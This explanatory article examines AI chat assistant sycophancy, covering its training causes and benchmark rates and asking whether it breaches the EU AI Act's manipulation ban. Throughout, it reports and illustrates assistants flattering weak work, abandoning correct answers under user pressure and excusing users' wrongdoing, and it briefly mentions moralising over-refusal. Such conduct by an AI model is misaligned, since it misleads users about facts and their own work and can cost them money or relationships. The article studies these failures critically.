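# Whether sycophancy in chat assistants can breach legal bans on manipulation

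## What sycophancy is and how training produces it

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI chat assistant to agree with, praise or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. A chat assistant is a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, unlike a companion app, which a company sells for emotional companionship. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained first to predict what comes next in a large body of text and then to answer questions. Researchers have measured sycophancy since about 2022. It made the news in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

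Laws in the European Union and the United States forbid businesses to manipulate or deceive people, or to exploit their weaknesses. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain manipulative AI techniques, consumer law bans misleading commercial conduct more generally, and some US states have passed statutes aimed at chatbots. Most of the older rules were developed to deal with people who want something from a victim and choose a technique to get it. Sycophancy is hard to fit under these rules because training can produce it without anyone asking for it. Whether it can still count as unlawful manipulation depends first on what the behaviour is, where it comes from and how common it is.

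### Four forms of the behaviour

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a briefing by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, describes a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. The pattern covers several behaviours that researchers usually test separately.

One form of sycophancy is giving up a correct answer under pressure. For example, a user asks whether antibiotics cure flu, and the assistant says they do not, because a virus causes flu. The user replies, "No, I'm sure they do," but offers no evidence. The assistant then apologises and agrees that antibiotics will clear it up.

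An assistant may also echo the user's opinions. For example, when asked what it thinks of rent control, it might tell a user who says he is a landlord that the policy does more harm than good, but tell a tenants' organiser that it keeps communities together.

Sycophancy also includes praising weak work. For example, a user asks for honest feedback on her plan for a café, which she will fund with her savings. The plan leaves out the rent. The assistant calls it "a thoughtful, investor-ready vision" and suggests a warmer font without mentioning the omission.

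Social sycophancy, the term researchers use for validating a user's conduct or self-image, is harder to identify. For example, a man tells an assistant that he has been reading his girlfriend's messages for a month and wonders if he went too far. The assistant replies that his need for reassurance is completely understandable and that he clearly cares about honesty.

A rule against false information is easier to apply to the flu answer, which contains a false statement that anyone can check, than to the reply to the boyfriend, which contains nothing so easy to refute. Yet the reply to the boyfriend may do more to change what he does next.

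An assistant should agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement" as sycophancy, meaning that the assistant endorses something that called for correction, qualification or resistance.

### How training rewards agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A company shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model (some papers call it a preference model), which predicts how highly people would rate an answer to a given prompt. The assistant then writes new answers, most of which no person ever sees. The reward model scores them in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make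 high-scoring answers more likely.

A hypothetical example shows how a slight preference among raters can become a habit of the model. Suppose that raters comparing two otherwise equal answers pick the more agreeable one 55 times in 100. In the standard set-up, the difference between two answers' reward scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other, so the agreeable answer scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then pushes the model towards high scores, with a penalty of strength β for straying from its starting behaviour. The theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1 the multiplier is about 7.4, so a model that began by agreeing half the time ends by agreeing 88% of the time. Nothing in the training rewards the model for matching the raters' 55–45 split. Real reward models also respond to truthfulness,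 clarity and many other qualities, which can favour the less agreeable answer.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this explanation on commercial assistants. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They examined five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error in their analysis, even where they could identify the right one. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy dropped by as much as 27%. One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user expressed doubt.

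The same researchers then tested which features of an answer predicted human raters' preferences. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's datasets, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but its effect was small. No single feature shifted the probability of preference by more than about 6%, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

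Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. When they instead drew many candidate answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. The reward model did worst on the most difficult misconceptions in their set, where it scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a helpful correction 45% of the time.

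Newer data confirm that raters lean slightly towards agreement, though the results depend largely on whom a company asks and how. In the dataset family that Sharma's team had used, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators slightly preferred the less validating one.

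The Meta team also found that a small bias grew during training. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge in place of human raters, and gave the judge grading instructions that stressed either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. The rates of inappropriate agreement under the two kinds of instruction differed by 0.34 points after 10 training steps and by 2.95 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked the twenty values because they were likely to show the effect, so the result is a poor guide to its size in a commercial assistant. The experiment is interesting for the law because another AI model wrote the instructions from a request that never mentioned sycophancy, yet those for "social harmony" still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

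A more direct challenge to the RLHF account appeared in November 2026. Developers usually train a model first on raw text, then on example conversations that show it how an assistant should answer (supervised fine-tuning), and finally on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three open models, using three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the social sycophancy benchmark, the largest increase generally came during supervised fine-tuning, which raised Tülu 3's score from 47.5% to 74.5%.

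Yang and colleagues name the main limits of this evidence. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so the human bias towards agreement may have entered through that data. The preferred answers in their preference data also scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones, in all three model families. RLHF looks like one of several causes, and probably not the main one in every model.

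The correction is legally awkward for the companies. If raters are the source, a company can say that sycophancy came from its users' tastes, but if the source is a collection of example conversations, the company or a supplier chose them.

Some sycophancy also arises after training. Many assistants keep a profile of the user and place it before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found that a matching one-paragraph profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

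### How sycophantic current assistants are

There is no single rate of sycophancy because each benchmark measures something different. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, the best-known measure of social sycophancy, which uses personal advice questions and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Across eight models, the assistants offered emotional validation in 76% of replies to the advice questions, compared with 22% for human respondents. They accepted the premise of the question in 90%, compared with 60% for humans. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models excused the conduct in 42% of cases on average, with a range from 18% to 65%. This last figure matters most here, because sympathy alone is not a defect and a high validation score may reflect only politeness.

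*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) makes that criticism of ELEPHANT and scores separately whether the assistant holds to the evidence and whether it acknowledges what the user feels. In each test conversation, a simulated user presses for a preferred answer over five messages. In September 2026, eight recent models gave way or flattered in between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 such conversations. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%. About a third of the failures were severe, and nearly all came after the first reply. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, where they had two versions, favoured the one that had made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, fail. The rates therefore measure how assistants behave under pressure, not how often an ordinary user meets the problem.

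The same study shows how much a company can reduce sycophancy just by changing the system prompt, a standing instruction that it places ahead of every conversation. When Pulipaka and colleagues used one to tell the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But Gemini also became colder, ignoring or misrepresenting the user's feelings in 41.8% of the conversations that tested for this, up from 5.5%. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder, although the team had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

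Models are more likely to give in during longer arguments. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user defended a false belief for up to 25 turns, and a model failed only if it asserted the falsehood in its own voice. Four commercial models failed in 25% to 51% of conversations within five turns, and in 65% (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 97% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) within 25. Each total includes 2 to 8 percentage points from conversations in which the model was wrong from the start. Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns about everyday topics like how traffic lights detect cars, but a user with a delusion might well do so. Ignorance is a poor explanation for most of these failures. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning a model wrote before answering, it usually still contained the correct position when the model gave in.

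Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked whether the feedback loops typical of AI agents increase sycophancy. Six models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and a user then contradicted them. The models abandoned a correct judgment in 13% to 27.5% of trials, and average accuracy fell by a reported 6.3 points. That fall is inconsistent with Jittham's other figures. On a yes-or-no question, the fall in accuracy should equal the right answers lost minus the right answers gained, and the averages for those (19.4% and 6.1% of trials) imply a fall of about 13 points. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now. The study does little more than add some support for the view that pushback alone changes answers.

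OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanies a release, that it had made significant advances in minimising sycophancy. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called sycophancy "markedly improved" over the previous Sonnet model, with slightly more "wet blanket" replies that discourage or moralise. Both claims are relative to earlier models, and Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted the user's false belief in 74% of Tang's longest conversations, in a test where it also served as the judge. Newer generations are not always less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview at 1.42 on a five-point sycophancy scale, and a generation between them did worse.

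Nearly all of these numbers are open to the objection that they don't show how people perceive the answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, sorted the existing studies into five methods of measurement and found none that asked people about this. Sycophancy ordinarily means insincere flattery for gain, which assumes a human motive, so they prefer the term "agreeableness bias" when there is no evidence of how people receive the answers. The studies they reviewed date mostly from 2022 to 2024, but the newer benchmarks also rely on AI judges and simulated users. People have checked samples of the judges' verdicts, which shows that the labels are reasonable but not what real users felt or believed. The finding that assistants give way still stands, but the benchmarks are weak evidence under any legal test that depends on the effect on a person.

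### Who answers, and to whom

The AI Act divides responsibility between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name; OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, such as a clinic whose staff use Claude to draft replies to patients. A business that puts its own brand on a chatbot built on another firm's model may count as a provider, and someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither. Among the causes of sycophancy, only the provider controls the training data and the reward model, but a deployer can often write the system prompt, which made a very large difference in the FIGS tests.

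It also matters who brings the case. A public authority enforces a ban like the AI Act's against a company. It investigates, can order the company to stop and can impose a fine, and no injured person has to come forward. A US state also enforces a public rule when it sues under its consumer protection law, though it does so in court. A claim for damages is brought by someone who has suffered a loss, or by that person's family, to get compensation. The claimant must normally prove the loss, some fault or defect on the company's side, and a causal link between them.

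Measurements like those above, which give a failure rate over several hundred conversations, can help an authority judge a general practice. They are little help to a single claimant, who needs the record of what the assistant wrote to one person and some reason to think that a less agreeable answer would have led that person to act differently.

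## The EU ban on manipulative and deceptive AI techniques

The AI Act's rule on manipulation is Article 5(1)(a), part of a list of AI practices that the EU bans outright. Since 2 February 2025, nobody may place on the EU market, put into service or use an AI system that relies on subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the techniques distort people's behaviour in a seriously harmful way.

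The most detailed guide to the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) ("the Guidelines"). The Commission published them two days after the ban took effect and formally adopted them that July, according to the Italian legal site BioDiritto (2025). The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The Commission calls its examples "merely indicative".

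In paragraphs 60 to 62 of the February text, the Commission breaks the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
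4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this link as a fifth condition. Treating it as a separate condition makes sense for sycophancy, because it may be the hardest part to prove.

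### How the ban widened after 2021

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, was much narrower. As García Majado recounts in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, its ban on manipulative techniques covered only subliminal ones, meaning sounds, images or video that people cannot perceive. A chatbot's written answers would rarely have qualified. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding manipulative and deceptive techniques, because people can notice an influence and still be unable to resist it. García Majado's example is a chatbot used to get people to reveal their passwords.

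The legislators also extended the ban to systems that modify behaviour without being intended to. The 2021 text covered only systems intended to do so, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Parliament also added financial and economic harm. The original proposal would not have covered an assistant that flattered a user into losing her savings, for three reasons: the flattery was visible, nobody intended the result, and the harm was only financial.

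The new wording requires techniques to be "purposefully" manipulative, yet it treats their "effect" on behaviour as enough. The grammar also leaves it unclear whether "purposefully" applies to "deceptive" too. The European Commission treats subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques as three alternatives, so it applies the adverb only to "manipulative". If the Court of Justice agrees, authorities will find it easier to act against sycophancy as deception than as manipulation.

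### Whether flattery is a banned technique

Consider again the user whose café plan left out the rent, and whose assistant called it "investor-ready" and suggested a warmer font.

Her case for a subliminal technique is weak. The European Commission has in mind things like images that flash by too quickly to register and voices hidden under other sounds, whereas she can read every word of the praise. Parts of the Commission's account are broader. Its examples include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that a person fails to notice another, and the remark about the font does distract from the rent. The Commission also describes subliminal influence as influence whose workings or effects the person is unaware of, and few users know how a reward model shaped the answer they are reading. But few people know how a search engine ranks its results either, and a reading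 that made all such influence subliminal would make the word almost meaningless.

Sycophancy more closely matches purposefully manipulative techniques, which the Act does not define. In paragraph 67, the European Commission describes these as techniques that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence, alter or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities, and AI systems can make them more effective by adapting to the individual. Flattery relies on a common bias, people's readiness to believe good things about themselves, and a sycophantic assistant adapts its opinions to the user.

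In paragraph 68, the Commission gives the example of "personalised manipulation", in which a system uses personal data to write highly persuasive messages. An assistant that stores a profile of its user is closer to this than one that starts afresh each time, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that such profiles tend to increase sycophancy. Users' ability to recognise flattery doesn't help the company either, because Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist".

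The difficulty is establishing what the assistant aims to do. A con artist might praise the café plan to get its author to buy a coffee machine. Training on human preferences rewards an assistant for answers that people like, whether or not they act on them. A provider can therefore argue that its assistant aims to please, which is different from aiming to influence behaviour, and that the investment in the café was a by-product.

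This argument is good but not conclusive. Approval is also something people do, particularly when a company trains its model on thumbs-up clicks or on how often users come back. The European Commission also accepts, in paragraph 69, that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, because reinforcement learning from human feedback "can be 'gamed'". A footnote to that passage cites a paper with "sycophancy" in its title. However, "merely incidental" manipulation falls outside the definition if the provider has taken appropriate steps against significant harm where such harm is reasonably likely. It is doubtful whether ordinary flattery counts as purposefully manipulative, and the answer may depend on what the company rewarded.

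The definition of deceptive techniques is easier to meet. Under paragraph 70, a system uses one if it presents false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. The European Commission adds that an AI system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance at the task its developers set. This resembles the usual explanation of sycophancy, which is that models learn to give agreeable answers because those answers score better.

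An assistant that tells a user that antibiotics cure flu has presented false information. "Investor-ready" is partly opinion, but it implies that the plan contains what an investor would look for, and the plan omits rent. The reply to the man who had been reading his girlfriend's messages is harder to call deceptive, because the assistant tells him that his need for reassurance is understandable, which may well be true.

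Praise can also mislead people about what it is based on. Someone who asks for honest feedback takes the answer as a judgment of the work. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it, so part of the praise had nothing to do with the text. An authority could run the same check on business plans by submitting each plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the answers. A large difference would be good evidence that the feedback misled the people who asked for it, even if no sentence in it was false.

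### Flattery as lawful persuasion

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes in paragraphs 127 to 131. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about the system's objectives, gives accurate information and lets people judge for themselves. Manipulation is mostly covert and leads people to decisions they might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play". It often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, whereas persuasion tends to benefit both sides.

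A provider can argue that flattery is one of the most open forms of influence. Users can see the compliment, adults are used to discounting compliments, and many people enjoy them or even ask for them. A user who writes "I'm giving a speech in ten minutes, tell me it's good" wants encouragement and knows not to treat the answer as an assessment of the speech. The Commission gives weight to this kind of consent. In its example, even a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is transparent about them and its users freely agree.

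However, the user sees the compliment but not the reason for it. The café owner believes the assistant praised her plan because the plan is good. If she knew that it tends to praise whatever users present as their own work, she would probably rely on it less, and under the Commission's own test that points to manipulation. People discount a friend's praise because they know the friend is kind, but they have no such reason to discount praise from a machine that seems to have no stake in the matter.

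This second view is more convincing in the café case, where the user asked for honesty and did not get it, than in the speech case, where the user got what he asked for. An assistant that fails the test for lawful persuasion does not necessarily breach the ban, which covers only practices that meet all four conditions. This leaves a wide range of influence that is neither lawful persuasion in the Commission's sense nor prohibited manipulation, and much everyday sycophancy probably belongs there.

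The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans in Article 5 narrowly, since violations interfere most with the freedom of others and carry the highest fines (paragraph 57). That favours the company wherever the definitions are unclear, for instance on whether aiming to please users counts as aiming to influence their behaviour. The Commission is more generous to users when it discusses harm, citing the Act's goal of "a high level of protection" and asking authorities to consider indirect as well as direct effects.

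### The allowance for hallucinations

Chat assistants sometimes state invented facts (known as hallucination), and they would be impossible to sell if a ban on deception covered every such error. In paragraph 73 the European Commission therefore says that a generative system that "incidentally" presents false information might not count as deceptive, given the state of the art. This applies particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The Commission mentions other conditions besides a warning, and its wording is more guarded than the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, which describes an exemption for any provider that has warned its users.

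*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) classifies sycophancy as a kind of hallucination. Its category of "sycophancy hallucination" covers excessive praise, flattering bias and a subservient tone. The three legal scholars want stricter regulation, but their classification would benefit providers by letting them claim the allowance for hallucinations for nearly everything a sycophantic assistant writes.

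The classification helps describe how a language model can go wrong, but it fits the legal allowance badly. An assistant that invents a court case out of ignorance would probably invent it for anyone, whereas a sycophantic assistant changes its answers to suit what each person seems to want. The sycophantic assistant also often has the right answer available, as Tang and colleagues saw in the reasoning of models that gave in.

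The allowance also depends on what the provider could have done. Pulipaka and colleagues sharply reduced Gemini's sycophancy by changing only the system prompt, although the model became colder. Given that result, a provider that has tried nothing will find it hard to argue that the state of the art prevented it from reducing sycophancy. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes is also a weak defence, because it gives users a reason to check a date or a dosage but little reason to doubt a compliment. People also ask general-purpose assistants health questions every day, even if the provider did not intend that use.

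### The café plan tested against each condition

Suppose the user has €60,000 in savings. She discusses her plan to open a café with the assistant three times and mentions that all her savings will go into it, and the assistant praises the plan each time. She signs a lease, the café closes within a year, and she loses the money. The assistant runs in its maker's own app, which carries the usual notice that it can make mistakes. The maker never wanted her to invest in anything.

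| Requirement | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | Met | The company offers the assistant in the EU under its own name |
| Subliminal technique | Unmet | She could read all of the praise |
| Purposefully manipulative technique | Doubtful | Training rewarded approval, not investment |
| Deceptive technique | Doubtful, but arguable | She asked for honesty and got a misleading verdict |
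| Material distortion | Doubtful | She may have been going to invest anyway |
| Significant harm | Met | She lost all her savings |
| Causal link | Doubtful | Other things happened between the praise and the loss |

One kind of technique is enough, so sycophancy can still fall under the ban without being subliminal. The requirement of material distortion is a bigger obstacle. The European Commission, drawing on EU consumer law, does not require proof that the technique actually changed someone's decision, only that it is likely to do so or capable of it. Authorities normally judge this by the average member of the group that the system affects, but they can consider a particular person where the influence is highly personalised. The effect must also be substantial, and experiments are needed to establish whether flattery usually has such an effect.

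This condition is especially hard to apply to sycophancy. The Act requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, but someone who shows an assistant her business plan has usually half decided to pursue it, and the assistant encourages her. A breach is harder to show when a manipulator only removes people's doubts than when it gives them new ideas. Removing doubts can still matter, because the Commission's idea of an informed decision includes understanding the risks and benefits of each choice, and the assistant's praise may have stopped her from finding out about them.

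After the placing on the market, the harm is the easiest part of the case to prove. The European Commission judges whether harm is significant by considering, among other things, how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. Losing €60,000 that took twenty years to save should qualify as significant, unlike losing €50 on business cards.

Although the rent was missing from the plan, she must have learned the figure before she signed the lease, which complicates the causal link. An authority would have to show that the praise kept her from redoing the sums, for example through a message in which she asked whether the plan still worked and the assistant told her not to worry. Causes that the provider could neither foresee nor control, such as roadworks that closed the street for six months, do not count against it. But a provider can easily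 foresee that people will act on praise for their business plans, especially when they have said that their savings depend on the plan.

Taken alone, her case would probably fail. But the ban applies to the system, so an authority can look beyond one customer and ask whether the assistant regularly overpraises risky plans and whether serious losses are a reasonably likely result. The nearest example in the Guidelines is a chatbot meant to promote a healthy lifestyle. If it exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise to excess without rest or water, it falls under the ban even if the provider did not intend this. It is covered because some users will predictably follow the advice and come to serious harm, and the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent it. An assistant that tells exhausted runners they don't need rest days would come close to that example. One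 that praises a café plan is further away, mainly because the praise is less directly linked to the harm.

### Scholars who think the ban misses sycophancy

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent the harm that builds up in long relationships with chatbots. The main concern is chatbots that people use for therapy. A bot may reinforce someone's low mood for weeks, months or years through conversations that each look insignificant, until the person does something they would not otherwise have done. Krook also cites evidence that labels telling people they are talking to an AI can increase their trust in it.

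Recital 29 and the Commission answer part of Krook's argument. The recital expressly includes harms that accumulate over time, as Krook acknowledges, and the Commission adds that it does not matter when the harm appears as long as it is reasonably likely. The Commission also concedes in a footnote that a chatbot may distort people's behaviour despite a notice, so a label does not exempt a product from the ban. Krook's point that there may be no moment at which a recognisable technique occurs is harder to answer. The Act uses the word "decision". The Commission extends this to behaviour generally and takes account of how people form beliefs, which helps, but the ban would still not cover a person who slowly becomes more miserable without acting on it.

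Li and colleagues object that the word "purposefully" in the ban implies "absolute proof of manipulative purpose", and that the threshold of significant harm is too high. They think sycophancy is highly likely to escape the ban because it comes from the way a model generates text in response to its user, not from malicious design. They add that a model can distort someone's judgment without writing anything inaccurate.

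They overstate the problem of intent. At one point they describe the ban as covering only manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and harmful, but the Act lists subliminal techniques as one of three alternatives and also covers systems that have the prohibited effect without having it as their objective. They rely on the Guidelines for the meaning of significant harm but omit paragraph 69, in which the Commission says the ban includes systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets the ban the same way, though it agrees that the overall threshold is high and partly subjective.

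The Court of Justice could still side with Li and colleagues. Lawyers usually assume that each word in a statute has an effect, and it is hard to see what "purposefully" adds if a technique can qualify without a purpose. Their point about accurate but distorting answers is stronger. The man who read his girlfriend's messages heard nothing that an authority could prove false. Deception is therefore a poor basis for a case about him, and the only other basis is manipulation, to which "purposefully" applies. He may also have suffered no significant harm, although harm to the girlfriend would count under the Act too.

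The EU has since written bans that cover unintended behaviour more plainly. In July 2026 it amended Article 5 to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the new bans apply both to systems intended for that purpose and to systems for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A similar rule for manipulation would remove most of the argument about purpose, since sycophancy is both foreseeable and reproducible. The lack of such wording in the manipulation ban does not give companies a very persuasive argument that legislators chose to leave out unintended results, because they wrote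 that ban two years earlier and it already contains the word "effect".

### Fines and enforcement

Breaking Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines. According to the Guidelines, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

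The Act originally left most enforcement to national market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. The 2026 amendments changed who enforces the Act for some AI systems, including the best-known chat assistants. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

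The AI Office, part of the Commission, could already supervise a system built on a general-purpose model when the same provider had developed both. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, gives it sole authority over such systems, with some exceptions, and extends this to providers in the same corporate group. It also has sole authority over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on their makers' own models, so a case against one of those providers would now go to the AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Office has also gained new investigatory powers.

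National authorities remain responsible when the model and the product come from unrelated companies, such as when a bank builds a financial adviser on another firm's model and sells it under its own name. They also remain responsible for a clinic that uses Claude to draft letters to patients, because the AI Office's exclusive role covers deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group. A national authority that suspects the maker of a big assistant can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Office must respond within four months, either announcing that it intends to use its powers or explaining why it will not.

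The wording of the manipulation ban seems unchanged, since the recitals on Article 5 in the Official Journal of the European Union deal only with the new bans on sexual material. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, points out that the Guidelines of February 2025 do not cover them.

Although the Guidelines are not binding, the shift to the AI Office makes them more important, because the Commission wrote them and now decides whether to pursue the largest providers. If a company defended a sycophantic assistant by arguing that nobody intended the manipulation, it would be making that argument to the Commission, which rejected it in paragraph 69 of the Guidelines. The company could then argue before the Court of Justice that the Commission had read the Act too broadly.

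## Experiments on whether flattery changes what people decide

The woman who put €60,000 into a café had probably half decided to open it before she asked an assistant for feedback. The AI Act's ban applies only if a technique materially distorts behaviour, so an authority would need evidence that praise like the assistant's tends to change decisions. Randomised experiments with thousands of people have found that flattery makes people surer they are right, at least compared with criticism, but there is much less evidence that it changes what they do.

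### What material distortion demands

An authority has to prove only that flattery is likely to have a substantial effect on the average user, not that it changed anyone's decision. In paragraphs 76 to 84 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says the evidence can come from scientific research and from information about how the system affects people in real life. The Commission also says that, to make an informed decision, people need to understand the effects the AI system may have on their behaviour. Few people think about these effects when they ask an assistant for feedback.

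The average-person standard comes from consumer law, where it is not a statistical test, so an authority need not show that flattery changed the decisions of a fixed percentage of users. The exception for highly personalised influence also covers harmful effects on vulnerable groups. Sycophancy is a good candidate for this exception because the assistant agrees with each user about something different.

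The Guidelines are less clear about what to compare a decision with. In paragraph 68, the Commission refers to decisions that people would not have made without the manipulative techniques, and in paragraph 72 to behaviour that would not have happened without the interaction with the AI system. The difference matters in the café case because the owner might have forgotten the rent even with no assistant, whereas an assistant that didn't flatter her would probably have asked about it.

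It seems better to compare a flattering assistant with an honest one than with no assistant, because the Act bans techniques rather than chatbots. If the comparison were with no assistant, a company could add as much flattery as it liked to a useful product, as long as users did no worse than they would have alone.

### Quarrels and apologies

The best-known experiments come from a Stanford team led by Myra Cheng, who also led the ELEPHANT study. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a poster whom the Reddit forum had blamed for a quarrel, then read a reply that took either their side or the forum's. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a live model for eight turns.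 One version of the model endorsed users' conduct about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the other disapproved of it.

Participants then rated themselves on seven-point scales. The table gives the average difference between those who got the flattering reply and those who got the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
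|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments. Flattered participants there were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

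All of these are stated intentions, and people often fail to do what they say they will. The closest the experiments came to measuring behaviour was having participants write a letter to the other person in the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. So the kind of reply determined whether at least a quarter of them apologised or admitted fault. That is a large effect, but writing to someone in an imagined quarrel is much easier than apologising to a real partner.

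The experiments had no neutral condition, which is a more serious problem for a legal case. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with disapproval because they found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Some of the gap between the two conditions may therefore come from the criticism, which could have made people doubt themselves.

A follow-up by a team that includes Cheng gives some reason to doubt that flattery alone has a powerful effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, those with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but they are close enough that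 one would expect some effect on them if flattery alone were so powerful.

Whether disapproval is a fair comparison depends on what an honest assistant would have said. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had blamed the poster, so a critical reply is arguably the honest one. The real quarrels are harder to judge because Cheng, Lee and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, as they explain in the study's 2025 preprint. An honest assistant might well have found fault on both sides.

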